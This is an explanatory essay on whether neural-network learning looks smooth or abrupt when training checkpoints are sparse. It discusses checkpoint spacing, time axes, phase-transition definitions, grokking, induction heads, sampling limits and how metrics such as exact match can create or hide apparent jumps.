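# Telling smooth from abrupt learning when training checkpoints are sparse

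## What "smooth" and "abrupt" mean for a training run

A neural network learns through a long series of small corrections to its weights, the numbers that determine its output for each input. In each correction, called a training step, the training program runs the network on a batch of examples, measures how far its outputs are from the correct ones, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This error is called the loss, and a plot of loss against step number is a loss curve. Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and their loss typically falls fast at first and then more and more slowly.

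A loss curve averages over everything in the training text, so a researcher who wants to know when a model learned to add has to test it on sums at different checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one training step, and the checkpoint grid is the list of steps at which checkpoints were saved or evaluated. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained small language models on a billion tokens each and kept 30 checkpoints per model. They saved a checkpoint every million tokens near the start and every hundred million by the end. This roughly follows a log-spaced grid, in which each checkpoint's step is a constant multiple of the previous one (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), so the gaps grow as training proceeds.

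Thirty checkpoints is not many, mostly for practical reasons. Checkpoint size grows in proportion to model size, as *BitSnap* (2025), a paper on checkpoint compression, points out. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on training language models, reports that a 152-gigabyte model takes about 50 minutes to save to network storage, and that a training step of about 735 seconds took 965 when it coincided with a save. The book's recommended settings keep only the last two checkpoints. Saving a thousand checkpoints of that model would take 152 terabytes of storage and, over the same connection, five weeks. Each checkpoint would also have to be run on the same tests, so the compute needed for evaluation grows with the number of checkpoints.

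Engineers on the largest runs save often, but they do it to recover from crashes. *Checkmate* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on some 16,000 processors. With a save every 30 minutes, one failure means repeating 4,096 processor-hours of work on average. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, derives the best interval from a short formula. If a save takes C minutes and the run crashes F times a day, then saving every s minutes wastes 1440C/s + Fs/2 minutes a day. The first term is time spent saving, and the second is work lost to crashes, each of which destroys half an interval on average. The total is smallest at s = √(2880C/F), and the Ling-1T team settled on 48 minutes. The formula does not depend on what the model is learning, and a team that only wants to restart after a crash has no reason to keep last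 week's copies.

### A jump needs a size and a window

When a training curve shoots up, it is useful to ask how much the score rose and over how many steps, but not whether the change was discontinuous. Every training curve is a series of small jumps, because a score exists only at whole-numbered steps, with nothing between step 10,000 and step 10,001. The score itself also moves in jumps. On a test of 200 questions, for example, it changes only in increments of half a percentage point.

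A jump of size d within w steps is a rise in the score of at least d over at most w steps. Formally, S(t + h) − S(t) ≥ d for some t and some h with 0 < h ≤ w, where S(t) is the score at step t. The term means little unless both d and w are given. The transition width is the number of steps a score takes to go from 10% to 90% of its total rise. The onset is the step at which the score first passes a stated level and stays above it. The second condition matters because a noisy score can cross a level several times before it settles.

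Suppose a model's accuracy on some task follows a logistic curve, the standard S-shape, centred on step 10,500:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − 10,500)/100))

Its transition width is 2 × ln 9 × 100, or about 439 steps. Here is what two researchers would record if one saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and the other saved one every 10.

| Step (every 1,000) | Accuracy | Step (every 10) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
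| 9,000 | 0.0% | 10,480 | 45.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 10,490 | 47.5% |
| 11,000 | 99.3% | 10,500 | 50.0% |
| 12,000 | 100.0% | 10,510 | 52.5% |

One sees the model go from knowing nothing to knowing everything between two neighbouring checkpoints, while the other sees a gentle slope that never gains more than 2.5 points at a time. Both are correct, and they agree once they specify the size of the jump and the number of steps it spans. The most this curve rises in any h steps is tanh(h/400), which reaches 50 points at about 220 steps. So the curve contains a 50-point jump only if the window is at least about 220 steps.

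*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), a paper from a team at OpenAI, describes small networks trained on tables of modular arithmetic, with part of each table left out as a test. A network could memorise its training entries and then, much later, work out the missing ones, a pattern the team called grokking. In the best-known example, division modulo 97, accuracy on the training entries was close to perfect before step 1,000. Accuracy on the missing entries barely moved until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Whether that rise was fast depends on the window of training used to judge it, because it looks abrupt when plotted against the logarithm of the step number but may have taken up to nine-tenths of the run's steps.

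A judgment of "smooth" or "abrupt" also applies only to the score being measured. A model's total loss can fall smoothly while individual skills arrive abruptly, because the loss averages over skills that arrive at different times. For this reason, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, that a loss curve without a bump is not evidence against abrupt changes.

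### Four claims that go by one name

Someone who calls learning abrupt may mean that the score rose fast, that the rate of learning changed, that nobody could have predicted the rise, or that the mechanism inside the network changed in kind. One of these claims can be true when another is false, so each needs its own evidence. The literature often conflates them. *Position* (2023), a critique of common claims about language models, collects several incompatible definitions of "emergent" properties, one of which includes both sharpness and unpredictability.

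The rate of learning can change abruptly without a jump in the loss. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) describes loss deceleration, in which the improvement in a language model's loss slows abruptly early in training. On logarithmic axes, the loss curve looks like two straight lines joined at a bend. A test for changes in slope should detect this bend.

A rise can also be fast and still predictable. The standard example is the formation of induction heads in language models. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an induction head is one that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) saved dozens of checkpoints from each of several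 models and found that these heads form in a short stretch early in training, just as the model becomes much better at using earlier text. Yet Aoyama and colleagues could use two settings fixed before training, the batch size and the length of text the model reads at once, to calculate when the heads form. The calculated and observed times had a correlation of 0.986. Because they fitted the formula to finished runs, this correlation mainly measures how well it describes those runs rather than how well it would predict new ones, but the regularity still suggests that the timing is predictable.

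A fast rise does not have to mean a new mechanism, either. *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a blog post on the theory of machine learning, offers the analogy of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump grows steadily with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost nothing to near certainty in a short time, even though nothing new happens in her legs at one metre. Researchers have long disputed how many reported jumps in AI are of this kind, as part of a debate over metrics.

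A model's mechanism can change in kind without a sudden jump in any score. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue from complexity science that emergence means a reorganisation that permits a new and shorter description of a system. Their main example is fluid dynamics, which replaces the position and momentum of every molecule with a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, without requiring any abrupt change. On this view, most talk of emergence in language models concerns the wrong property. The view is right that speed is poor evidence about mechanism, but it is too strong if the worry is a dangerous skill appearing between two tests, because speed then matters whatever the mechanism.

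In grokking, a network's internals and its score change at different speeds within a single run. Barez and colleagues describe how the circuit that computes the general rule grows gradually during the long plateau, while the network still relies on memorised answers. Accuracy on unseen entries climbs once the general circuit dominates and the memorising parts fade. They also describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually became induction-like, and only their combined effect was sharp. The same learning can therefore be correctly described as smooth when measured by the internals and abrupt when measured by the score.

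### Training time and model size

Grokking and the formation of induction heads happen within a single run, whereas the phrase "emergent abilities" comes from comparing models of different scales. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They gathered dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance up to some scale and then rose well above it, and added that no one could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

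Each point on their charts is a separate finished model, but the charts are easy to misread as one model's progress over time because the horizontal axis usually shows training compute. Krakauer and colleagues relate that on three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. The last two differ in size more than thirteenfold with no model between them, so these data are also sparse, but along model size rather than training steps. The 80% score also doesn't show how the largest model learned addition. It might have done so within a hundred steps or over the whole second half of its training.

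A change that is abrupt over training also need not be abrupt across model sizes. Induction heads appear abruptly during training, but Aoyama and colleagues found that model size was not a significant predictor of the step at which they form, and the resulting formula for that step held for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, defines an ability as an average score over a stated set of questions, for a sequence of models indexed by size, training time or context length. A claim about jumps over one index is therefore a different claim from one about jumps over another. The difference matters for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer who tests one model every few thousand steps needs to know about jumps over training time, while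 a developer who tests a small model and then builds one ten times larger needs to know about jumps over size. Checkpoints from the small model can't show jumps over size directly, however many there are.

### What physicists mean by a phase transition

Papers on all of these phenomena borrow the term "phase transition" from physics, where it covers changes such as the boiling of water. Physicists vary a condition such as temperature (the control parameter) and track a quantity that distinguishes the phases, such as magnetisation (the order parameter). In the strict sense, a phase transition requires a singularity, which appears only in the limit of an infinitely large system. Any finite system gives a smooth curve, which steepens as the system grows if there is a transition and stays rounded at every size if there is only what physicists call a smooth crossover, so a steep curve at one size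 is not enough to distinguish the two.

Most machine-learning papers use "phase transition" more loosely. Wei and colleagues use it for a dramatic change in behaviour that no one would have predicted from smaller systems, which is mainly a claim about prediction. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, use it for a period in which the loss curve changes the direction of its bend and the change lasts. That definition sets no minimum speed, so a logistic curve satisfies it even if its transition width is half a million steps. Barez and colleagues say they use the phrase broadly and do not assume discontinuity. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) leaves open whether the ability to learn from examples in a prompt is a phase transition "in the technical sense", and Zhao regards the phrase as qualitative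 until someone specifies both an order parameter and a limit.

A few researchers have used the strict definition. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises work by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, who analysed grokking in a two-layer network as a transition between two stable states, memorising and generalising. When the favoured state changes from one to the other, the order parameter changes discontinuously, as density does when water boils.

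Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, ran the physicists' test on addition modulo a prime number p. They held the network fixed, treated p as the size of the system, and varied the fraction of the addition table that the network trained on. Their order parameter measured how far the network's internal activity concentrates in a few directions. Over 13 primes, with 50 runs in each condition, the change became sharper as p grew, around a shared boundary near 39% of the table. The variation between runs at that boundary kept growing with p, whereas in a smooth crossover it would level off. This is good evidence against the one levelling-off curve they compared it with, but they did not test other kinds of crossover. They also could not determine whether the order parameter itself changes discontinuously.

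When there are only a few checkpoints, the control parameter, meaning the quantity a study varies, matters more than whether the study calls the transition smooth or abrupt. Bi and colleagues varied the amount of data and measured each network in the settled final stretch of its run. Their boundary therefore separates networks that trained on less of the addition table from networks that trained on more. The number of steps a network took to learn addition is a separate measurement, and a network with enough data to be past the boundary could still have a transition width of tens of thousands of steps.

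## Choosing the checkpoints and the time axis

The choice of checkpoints limits what we can learn about how fast a score rises, whatever metric or test we use. These limits are simplest when the score never falls and has no noise.

### What the gap between two checkpoints can establish

Suppose a score has made less than 10% of its total rise at step 1,000 and more than 90% by the next checkpoint, at step 2,000. The whole transition lies between these checkpoints, so the transition width is under 1,000 steps. The two scores set no lower limit on the width, which could be 900 steps or only 3.

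Setting a lower limit on the transition width requires scores from partway through the rise. If two checkpoints both fall between 10% and 90% of the rise, the width is at least the distance between them. A single checkpoint in that range gives no firm limit, because the score could have jumped to 50% just before it and to 100% just after, but it does give a probabilistic one. If the rise is equally likely to start anywhere relative to the checkpoint grid, a rise of width W contains a checkpoint with probability W/g, where g is the gap between checkpoints and W is no larger than g. On a 1,000-step grid, a 50-step rise would contain a checkpoint only 5% of the time. A researcher who finds a single partway score can therefore say with 95% confidence that the transition took at least 50 steps. This argument fails if the researcher searched through many tasks and reported the one with a partway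 score.

A researcher with many tasks can estimate the average width of their transitions by counting how many contain a checkpoint. The expected share that do equals the average width divided by the gap between checkpoints, provided no transition is wider than the gap. If 12 of 40 skills show a partway score on a 1,000-step grid, their transitions took about 300 steps on average, though she can't estimate the width of any single one well.

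The same reasoning applies to jumps. If a score gains 90 points between two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, at least one of the ten 100-step windows between them must contain a gain of 9 points or more. We can't tell from these two checkpoints whether the score ever jumped 50 points within 100 steps.

Sparse checkpoints can sometimes rule out a jump. If the score never falls, a window no longer than the gaps between checkpoints overlaps at most two neighbouring gaps, so it can't contain a larger gain than those two gaps together. For example, if the score gains at most 4 points in every 1,000-step gap, it can't jump by more than 8 points within 1,000 steps. If the score can fall, this limit doesn't hold, because the score could rise and drop back between two checkpoints.

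### The chance of a checkpoint in mid-rise

If checkpoints are saved every 1,000 steps, a 300-step rise has a 0.30 chance of containing a checkpoint. On a doubling grid, the chance depends on when the rise happens. Checkpoints are ln 2 apart on a logarithmic scale, and a rise from step s to step e covers ln(e/s). The chance is therefore ln(e/s)/ln 2, or 1 if the step number at least doubles during the rise.

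| Rise | Doubling grid | Every 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,300 to 1,600 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Step 10,000 to 10,300 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Step 50,000 to 50,300 | 0.009 | 0.30 |
| Step 100,000 to 100,300 | 0.004 | 0.30 |

These probabilities apply when we don't know where the rise falls relative to the checkpoints. Once we know both, we can say with certainty whether the checkpoints miss the rise. A rise from 1,300 to 1,600, for example, falls entirely between checkpoints at 1,024 and 2,048, and also between checkpoints at 1,000 and 2,000.

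The two grids do equally well near step 1,440, which is 1,000/ln 2. Before that point the doubling grid is better for short rises, and after it the regular grid is better by a growing margin. A ratio smaller than 2 narrows the gaps but takes many more checkpoints. To guarantee a checkpoint inside a 300-step rise at step 50,000, the ratio has to be about 1.006, which requires about 830 checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 143,000. Even then, the gaps reach 600 steps by step 100,000, so the grid misses half of all 300-step rises there. Saving a checkpoint every 300 steps takes only about 470 checkpoints over the same range and misses none of these rises.

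Choosing a log-spaced grid means assuming that late transitions are slow, with widths that grow roughly in proportion to the step at which they occur. That may well be true of much of what a model learns, but researchers can't assume it when they are testing whether late transitions are fast.

### The grids of public models

Most researchers don't train the models they study, so they have to use the checkpoints that someone else chose to save. The most widely used set comes from Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. Each model has 154 checkpoints: step 0, the powers of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes two other recent families with very different gaps between checkpoints.

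| Model | Gap between released checkpoints | Largest gap as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Doubling to step 512, then 1,000 steps | 0.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | About 4 billion tokens (1,000 steps) | 0.07% |
| Apertus 8B | About 210 billion tokens | 1.4% |
| A pure doubling grid, for comparison | Doubles each time | 50% |

Relative to the step number, Pythia's checkpoints are sparsest from step 1 to step 2,000, where each comes at about twice the step of the one before. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) places the largest change in Pythia's readout, the matrix that turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token, between step 512 and about step 1,600. Step 1,000 is the only released checkpoint between those two points. The checkpoints are enough to show that the change came early, around 1% of the way through training, but not how much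 shorter than 1,000 steps it was.

A late first checkpoint also makes it hard to tell when something formed. Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. Adding one while the model writes strengthens that trait in its text. In Olmo 3, they could first extract working vectors at 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of training, after failing at 4.2 and 8.4 billion. In Apertus, they succeeded at the first checkpoint, 210 billion tokens in. The Apertus result is consistent with the Olmo 3 one, but it would have been the same if the vectors had formed after ten times as many tokens as in Olmo 3. Even in Olmo 3, the vectors may have formed before 13 billion tokens, because the method works only once the model can write coherent text.

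A study may also use only some of the released checkpoints. Olmo 3 has well over a thousand pretraining checkpoints, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues evaluated 17, spaced closely at the start of training and more widely later. One gap runs from 3.0 to 5.9 trillion tokens, nearly half the run. They found that a persona vector changes less and less from one evaluated checkpoint to the next. The sparse grid did little harm to this finding, because the gaps mostly widened over the same period, which biased the grid against it. But the 17 checkpoints would be weak evidence that nothing sudden happened in the second half of training.

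### Steps, logarithms and other clocks

The spacing of checkpoints and the axis of the plot are separate choices, although both often involve a logarithm. When both are logarithmic, a score that rises by the same amount at every step of a 65,536-step run can look abrupt. With checkpoints at every doubling from step 1, the plot has 17 points evenly spaced along the time axis. The first 13 are all at or below 6.25%, and the last four are at 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100%. Half of the rise falls in the last doubling, so the curve looks flat and then shoots up.

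The reason is that the slope on a logarithmic axis equals the slope per step multiplied by the step number:

dS/d(ln t) = t × dS/dt

On a logarithmic axis, the same gain per step looks ten times steeper at step 100,000 than at step 10,000. A linear axis instead makes early learning look abrupt. If a score rises in proportion to the logarithm of the step number over 143,000 steps, it makes half its rise by step 378, which looks like a vertical line at the left edge of a linear axis.

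Switching between a linear and a logarithmic time axis changes how steep a curve looks but not the limits on transition width. It can also change the estimated onset. If a score is 0% at step 50,000 and 100% at step 100,000, with no data in between to support any estimate, a straight line between the points crosses 50% at step 75,000 on a linear axis and at about step 70,700 on a logarithmic one.

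The step number is a debatable measure of training time. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, usually starts near zero and increases during a warm-up period. A thousand warm-up steps therefore move the weights less than a thousand later steps do, and a score might rise sharply just because the weights have started to move faster.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, checked for this kind of artefact. They trained three copies of BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words, with a warm-up of 10,000 steps. In every copy the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Within that drop they dated two events. Some attention heads began to focus on grammatically related words, and shortly afterwards the model's score on a test of English grammar began to climb. They dated each event with a formula that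 finds where a curve f bends upwards most sharply:

break(f, Δ) = the t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

The two brackets are the gains over the Δ steps just after and just before t, where Δ is a chosen distance such as 5,000 steps. Where no checkpoint existed at that distance, a value was filled in from the neighbouring checkpoints.

The formula finds a break in any curve, however gentle. On a logistic curve with a small Δ, it picks the point at 21% of the rise, whether the transition takes 400 steps or 400,000. The result also depends on the time axis. A score that rises at a constant rate per step has no bend on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis its sharpest bend is always at the end of the run. A break is therefore weak evidence of abruptness until someone has tried another time axis.

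Chen and colleagues replaced the step number with quantities such as the weight norm, which is the overall size of the weights, and the transitions remained. This counts against the idea that the loss fell steeply only because the weights were growing unusually fast at the time. The evidence is weaker than it may seem, because weights can change a great deal without growing. If the norm stalls while the model reorganises, a gradual change will look steep when plotted against the norm. The new axis also uses the same checkpoints, so it can't show anything that happened between them.

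Path length, the total distance the weights have travelled, avoids the stalling problem, but researchers have to estimate it by adding up straight lines between checkpoints. This can underestimate the real path length but never overestimate it. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, give a reason to think the difference matters. They compared the direction in which each of Pythia's weights moved over one 1,000-step gap with its direction over the next five gaps. In the 70-million-parameter model, agreement for the large weight matrices at times fell below chance, meaning that weights tended to turn back. Straight lines between checkpoints leave out reversals within a gap, and wider gaps leave out more of them. Because the gaps in a log-spaced grid widen as training goes on, a path length calculated on one will tend to understate movement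 late in training.

Some analyses measure time by counting checkpoints. *Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026) treats each change between neighbouring checkpoints as one unit of time. In its selection of 51 Pythia-70M checkpoints, one unit can be anywhere from 4 to 4,000 training steps. Wang and colleagues also count checkpoints, but they start measuring at step 7,000, where Pythia's checkpoints are evenly spaced, so their "short horizon" of five checkpoints is always 5,000 steps.

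Gaps between checkpoints can also hide the order of events. Two onsets within the same gap appear simultaneous, and on a log-spaced grid this happens more often late in training. *The Importance of Temporal Design* (Timmons and Preacher, 2015) gives an example from Collins and Graham's research on adolescents. Monthly surveys showed teenagers trying alcohol, tobacco and marijuana in separate stages, but when the surveys were ten months apart, the tobacco stage disappeared and teenagers seemed to take up alcohol and tobacco together.

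Chen and colleagues' claim that the attention pattern came before the grammar skill faces the same risk, but timing isn't their only evidence. They also trained models with a penalty on the attention pattern and compared them with normal models after 100,000 steps, a comparison that doesn't depend on how the checkpoints are spaced. The penalized models scored 0.67 on the grammar test, against 0.74 for the normal models.

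### Thinning a dense record

The most direct way to learn how sparse checkpoints affect a judgment of smooth or abrupt learning is to delete most of a dense record and see whether the judgment changes. Developmental psychologists have done this with infants. In *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?* (Adolph, Robinson and colleagues, 2008), parents in 11 families kept a daily checklist of 32 motor skills, such as crawling, standing and walking, and noted whether their child had done each one that day. This gave 261 usable series, each tracking one skill in one child, with nearly 100,000 entries in total.

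The researchers then kept only every second day, every third, and so on up to every 31st. They tried every possible starting day, since a 30-day schedule may give a different answer if it starts a day later. They filled each deleted day with the most recent entry they had kept. Together with the originals, this produced 129,456 series.

In the daily records, only 15.7% of series showed a single clean switch from absent to present. In the rest, the skill came and went, with an average of about 13 switches and as many as 72. Weekly sampling made 51% of these series look like a single clean switch. Monthly sampling did so for 91% of them, so that 92.7% of all series appeared to have a single clean switch. The share of switches still visible fell fastest as the sampling interval widened from one day to a few days. One infant switched 21 times between standing and not standing, but at 14-day intervals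 his record looked the same as that of a child who started standing one day and stood every day after that.

Thinning also shifted the estimated onsets. To decide when a skill had become stable, Adolph and colleagues kept a running total that added 1 for each day the child performed the skill and shrank by a fifth overnight. A skill counted as stable once the total passed 75% of its maximum, and they traced the onset back to where the total had started to climb. Starting from zero, the total passes that level after seven consecutive days of the skill. In a weekly record, a single positive entry fills all seven days, so thinning makes the criterion easier to meet.

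| Days between observations | Average error in onset | Onsets wrong by more than 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.3 days | 7.7% |
| 20 | 11.1 days | 21.4% |
| 30 | 15.1 days | 37.5% |

Some of this error comes from shuffling rather than thinning. To get more series, the researchers also shuffled the days within each two-week block, and this alone produced an average error of 4.3 days in the daily records. With 30-day sampling, the average error is about half the gap between visits, as expected if a clean switch fell at a random point in that gap. The share of onsets dated too late rose from 34% with weekly sampling to 59% with 30-day sampling, while the share dated too early hardly changed.

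There is some evidence against the objection that the wavering is noise, perhaps from careless record-keeping. Most of the parents were academics or doctoral students with experience of behavioural research, and in an earlier study of 95 less select families, home visits agreed with similar diaries on 11 of 12 measures. Parents who had seen a skill once were also more likely to imagine it the next day than to overlook it, which would have reduced the number of switches. Adolph and colleagues prefer the explanation that ability grows steadily and stays near the cut-off for a while, so the child passes on good days and fails on bad ones.

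They concede that daily sampling can also mislead. If a child goes overnight from never doing something to doing it on 95% of days, a 100-day record will still contain about 11 switches, even though the change was abrupt. A 15-day moving average distinguishes this from a real period of wavering. Thinning the record would also hide the extra switches, but it would make the onset date less accurate and hide any real wavering.

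The gap between a failure and a pass is an upper limit on transition width only if the score never falls, but language models also pass a question at one checkpoint and fail it at the next. When that happens, the failure may come weeks after the first success, and the pass may come weeks before the last failure, so the transition can be longer than the gap.

Height shows the opposite bias. Adolph and colleagues describe work by Lampl and others, who measured infants every day and found that they grow in bursts. An infant can grow 1.65 cm in one day and then not at all for days or weeks. Weekly measurements show fewer, larger bursts with longer pauses between them. Quarterly or yearly measurements give the smooth curves of a standard growth chart. Sensors implanted in lambs' legs took a reading every 167 seconds and revealed bursts within a single day, with 90% of the growth occurring while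 the lambs lay down.

Sparse data can make a gradual change look sudden or a sudden one look gradual. Present-or-absent data usually make change look sudden, because there are no intermediate values to record. Measured quantities usually make it look gradual, because people join the points with a line. The appearance depends on how much of the change falls between two consecutive measurements. A year of growth in height contains dozens of bursts, which average out. If a single burst makes up the entire rise, even a finely measured score will look like a step on a coarse grid, as the logistic curve centred on step 10,500 did with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. A model's total loss is more like height because it averages over many skills, while its score on one narrow task is more like standing.

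Honarvar recently applied the thinning method to neural networks. He trained five very small language models to complete repeated sequences, saving the weights every 100 steps for 100,000 steps. He then broke the recorded changes into modes, which are directions along which many weights move together, and counted how many modes were needed to explain 90% of the effect on the model's outputs. Next, he repeated the analysis with wider gaps between checkpoints.

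| Steps between checkpoints | Modes needed | Overlap of the five leading modes with those at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 200 | 2.2 | 0.85 |
| 500 | 2.0 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.53 |

The count barely changes, but the modes themselves change a lot. A researcher with the 1,000-step record could correctly conclude that a handful of modes dominate, but couldn't reliably identify which ones. As with the infants, the sparser record looks simpler than the dense one. Honarvar didn't measure how well any method detects jumps, so the test provides no direct evidence about them. He also used a single starting point for each spacing, whereas Adolph and colleagues used all of them, and he didn't analyse every step, so the 100-step record may itself be too coarse.

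Anyone with one densely saved run can do the same for jumps by thinning its checkpoints to the study's spacing, from every possible starting point, and counting how often a rise known to be gradual looks abrupt. The resulting frequency applies to other runs only if their transitions have similar widths.

### Why the Nyquist rule does not settle the spacing

According to the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, a signal with no frequencies above B can be reconstructed exactly from samples taken at a rate above 2B. People hear frequencies up to about 20,000 cycles per second, so digital audio needs more than 40,000 samples per second. One might look for a similar minimum rate for saving checkpoints during training.

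The theorem requires knowing the highest frequency in the signal. For audio, the limit of human hearing sets it. For a training curve, the highest frequency limits how fast the score can change, which is the question in dispute. By Bernstein's inequality, if an accuracy between 0 and 100% contains only frequencies that a 1,000-step grid can capture, it can't rise by more than about 0.16 points per step, so a 50-point rise takes at least 320 steps. Using the theorem to justify a 1,000-step grid therefore assumes that there is no 50-point jump within 300 steps. A perfect step contains arbitrarily high frequencies, so no sampling rate is enough to capture it.

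The theorem in this form also assumes evenly spaced samples, so it doesn't apply to log-spaced grids. Adolph and colleagues reject it for child development because growth and learning are rarely periodic and nobody knows the relevant timescale beforehand. Timmons and Preacher reject it for most psychological variables for similar reasons.

Timmons and Preacher used simulations to test how the number and timing of measurements affect curve fitting. They generated data from six types of curve, with 6, 11, 16 or 21 measurements spaced evenly or bunched at the start, middle, end or both extremes. They fitted the right type of curve to each dataset, 1,000 times per condition, and checked how well they recovered its parameters. For curves that aren't simple polynomials, bunching the measurements where the curve bends most generally worked best. For a power curve, which bends most at the start,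 that meant measuring early. This helps explain the appeal of log-spaced grids, because a language model's loss typically follows something like a power curve. But a grid that is good for fitting the loss can still be poor for catching a late jump in one skill.

An S-curve bends most at its foot and shoulder and is almost straight at its steepest point. For the logistic curve centred on step 10,500, the sharpest bends are near steps 10,370 and 10,630. Nobody could know these positions before the run. Collins and Graham call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the right spacing depends on the shape of the curve, and finding the shape requires a spacing. Adolph and colleagues recommend a coarse first pass to find the period of change, then a dense second pass that starts well before the apparent onset, because onsets estimated from coarse samples tend to be late. For a neural network, the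 second pass means retraining from an earlier checkpoint and saving more often.

A researcher can decide in advance on W, the number of steps in the narrowest transition she wants to be able to recognise as gradual. Checkpoint gaps of at most W steps guarantee one checkpoint inside every rise of that width. Gaps of at most W/2 guarantee two, and so a firm lower limit on the transition's width. A sensible grid doubles its gaps until they reach W/2, then keeps them constant. Pythia's grid has this form, with constant gaps of 1,000 steps, so after the early doublings it guarantees two partway scores only for rises that take at least 2,000 steps.

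## Choosing a metric that neither creates nor hides a jump

Two researchers can evaluate the same checkpoints and disagree about whether the model learned abruptly, simply because they score its answers differently. A thresholded metric gives credit only when an answer passes a cut-off. Exact match, for example, gives 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise. A continuous metric, such as the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, registers partial progress. Thresholded metrics tend to make learning look abrupt, while averages over many tasks tend to make it look gradual.

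### How exact match sharpens a curve

Suppose an answer is L tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that every token is right is p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. For a ten-token answer:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

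For a ten-token answer, almost all of the rise in exact match comes during the last fifth of the improvement in per-token accuracy, p. If p climbs at a constant rate from 0 to 1 over 100,000 steps, its transition width (the number of steps between 10% and 90%) is 80,000 steps. Exact match on ten tokens reaches 10% when p is 0.794 and 90% when p is 0.990, so its transition width is about 19,500 steps. With 100 tokens, it is about 2,200 steps.

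This sharpening is limited because the slope of p^L is L × p^(L−1) times the slope of p, so exact match can never rise more than L times as fast as p. On ten-token answers, a 50-point jump in exact match requires p to rise by at least 6.7 points in the same window, and that minimum is enough only if p goes from 93.3% to 100%. If p rose by less, the formula can't account for the jump.

The formula also assumes independent errors, which is rarely true. A model that gets one digit of a sum wrong is more likely to get the next one wrong. If errors always occurred together, exact match would equal p and there would be no sharpening. Most real tasks probably fall between full independence and this extreme.

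### The argument that emergent abilities are a mirage

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) used this reasoning to challenge the claim that abilities appear suddenly in larger models. A model's loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigns to the correct token, so exact match on an answer of L tokens is roughly e^(−L × loss). If the loss falls smoothly as models grow, exact match can stay near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climb quickly.

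Krakauer and colleagues give three-digit addition scores of 1%, 8% and 80% for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. Under the formula, −ln(accuracy) is proportional to the loss per token whatever the answer's length, and here it falls from 4.6 to 2.5 to 0.22. A power law through the first two values predicts a score of about 72% for the largest model, or 60% to 83% allowing for rounding in the published scores. The jump to 80% is therefore about what the two smaller models would have suggested, though this is only one task and the calculation was made with hindsight.

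Schaeffer and his co-authors tested the argument on four GPT-3 models, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Exact match stayed flat and then rose sharply on the longer answers. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. On this metric, performance improved steadily with model size.

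They also enlarged the test set and found that even the smallest models did better than chance, which a small test can easily fail to detect. A model that gets each token right half the time gets a ten-token answer right about once in 1,000 attempts, so it would score zero on a 200-question test 82% of the time. The test would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. A row of zeros before a rise is therefore poor evidence that the model was learning nothing during that time.

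They then ran a wider check on BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 language tasks. In a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities on these tasks, over 92% appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives 1 if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the truth, the sharp rises disappeared. The rescoring is better evidence than the 92% figure, which is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results used those two metrics.

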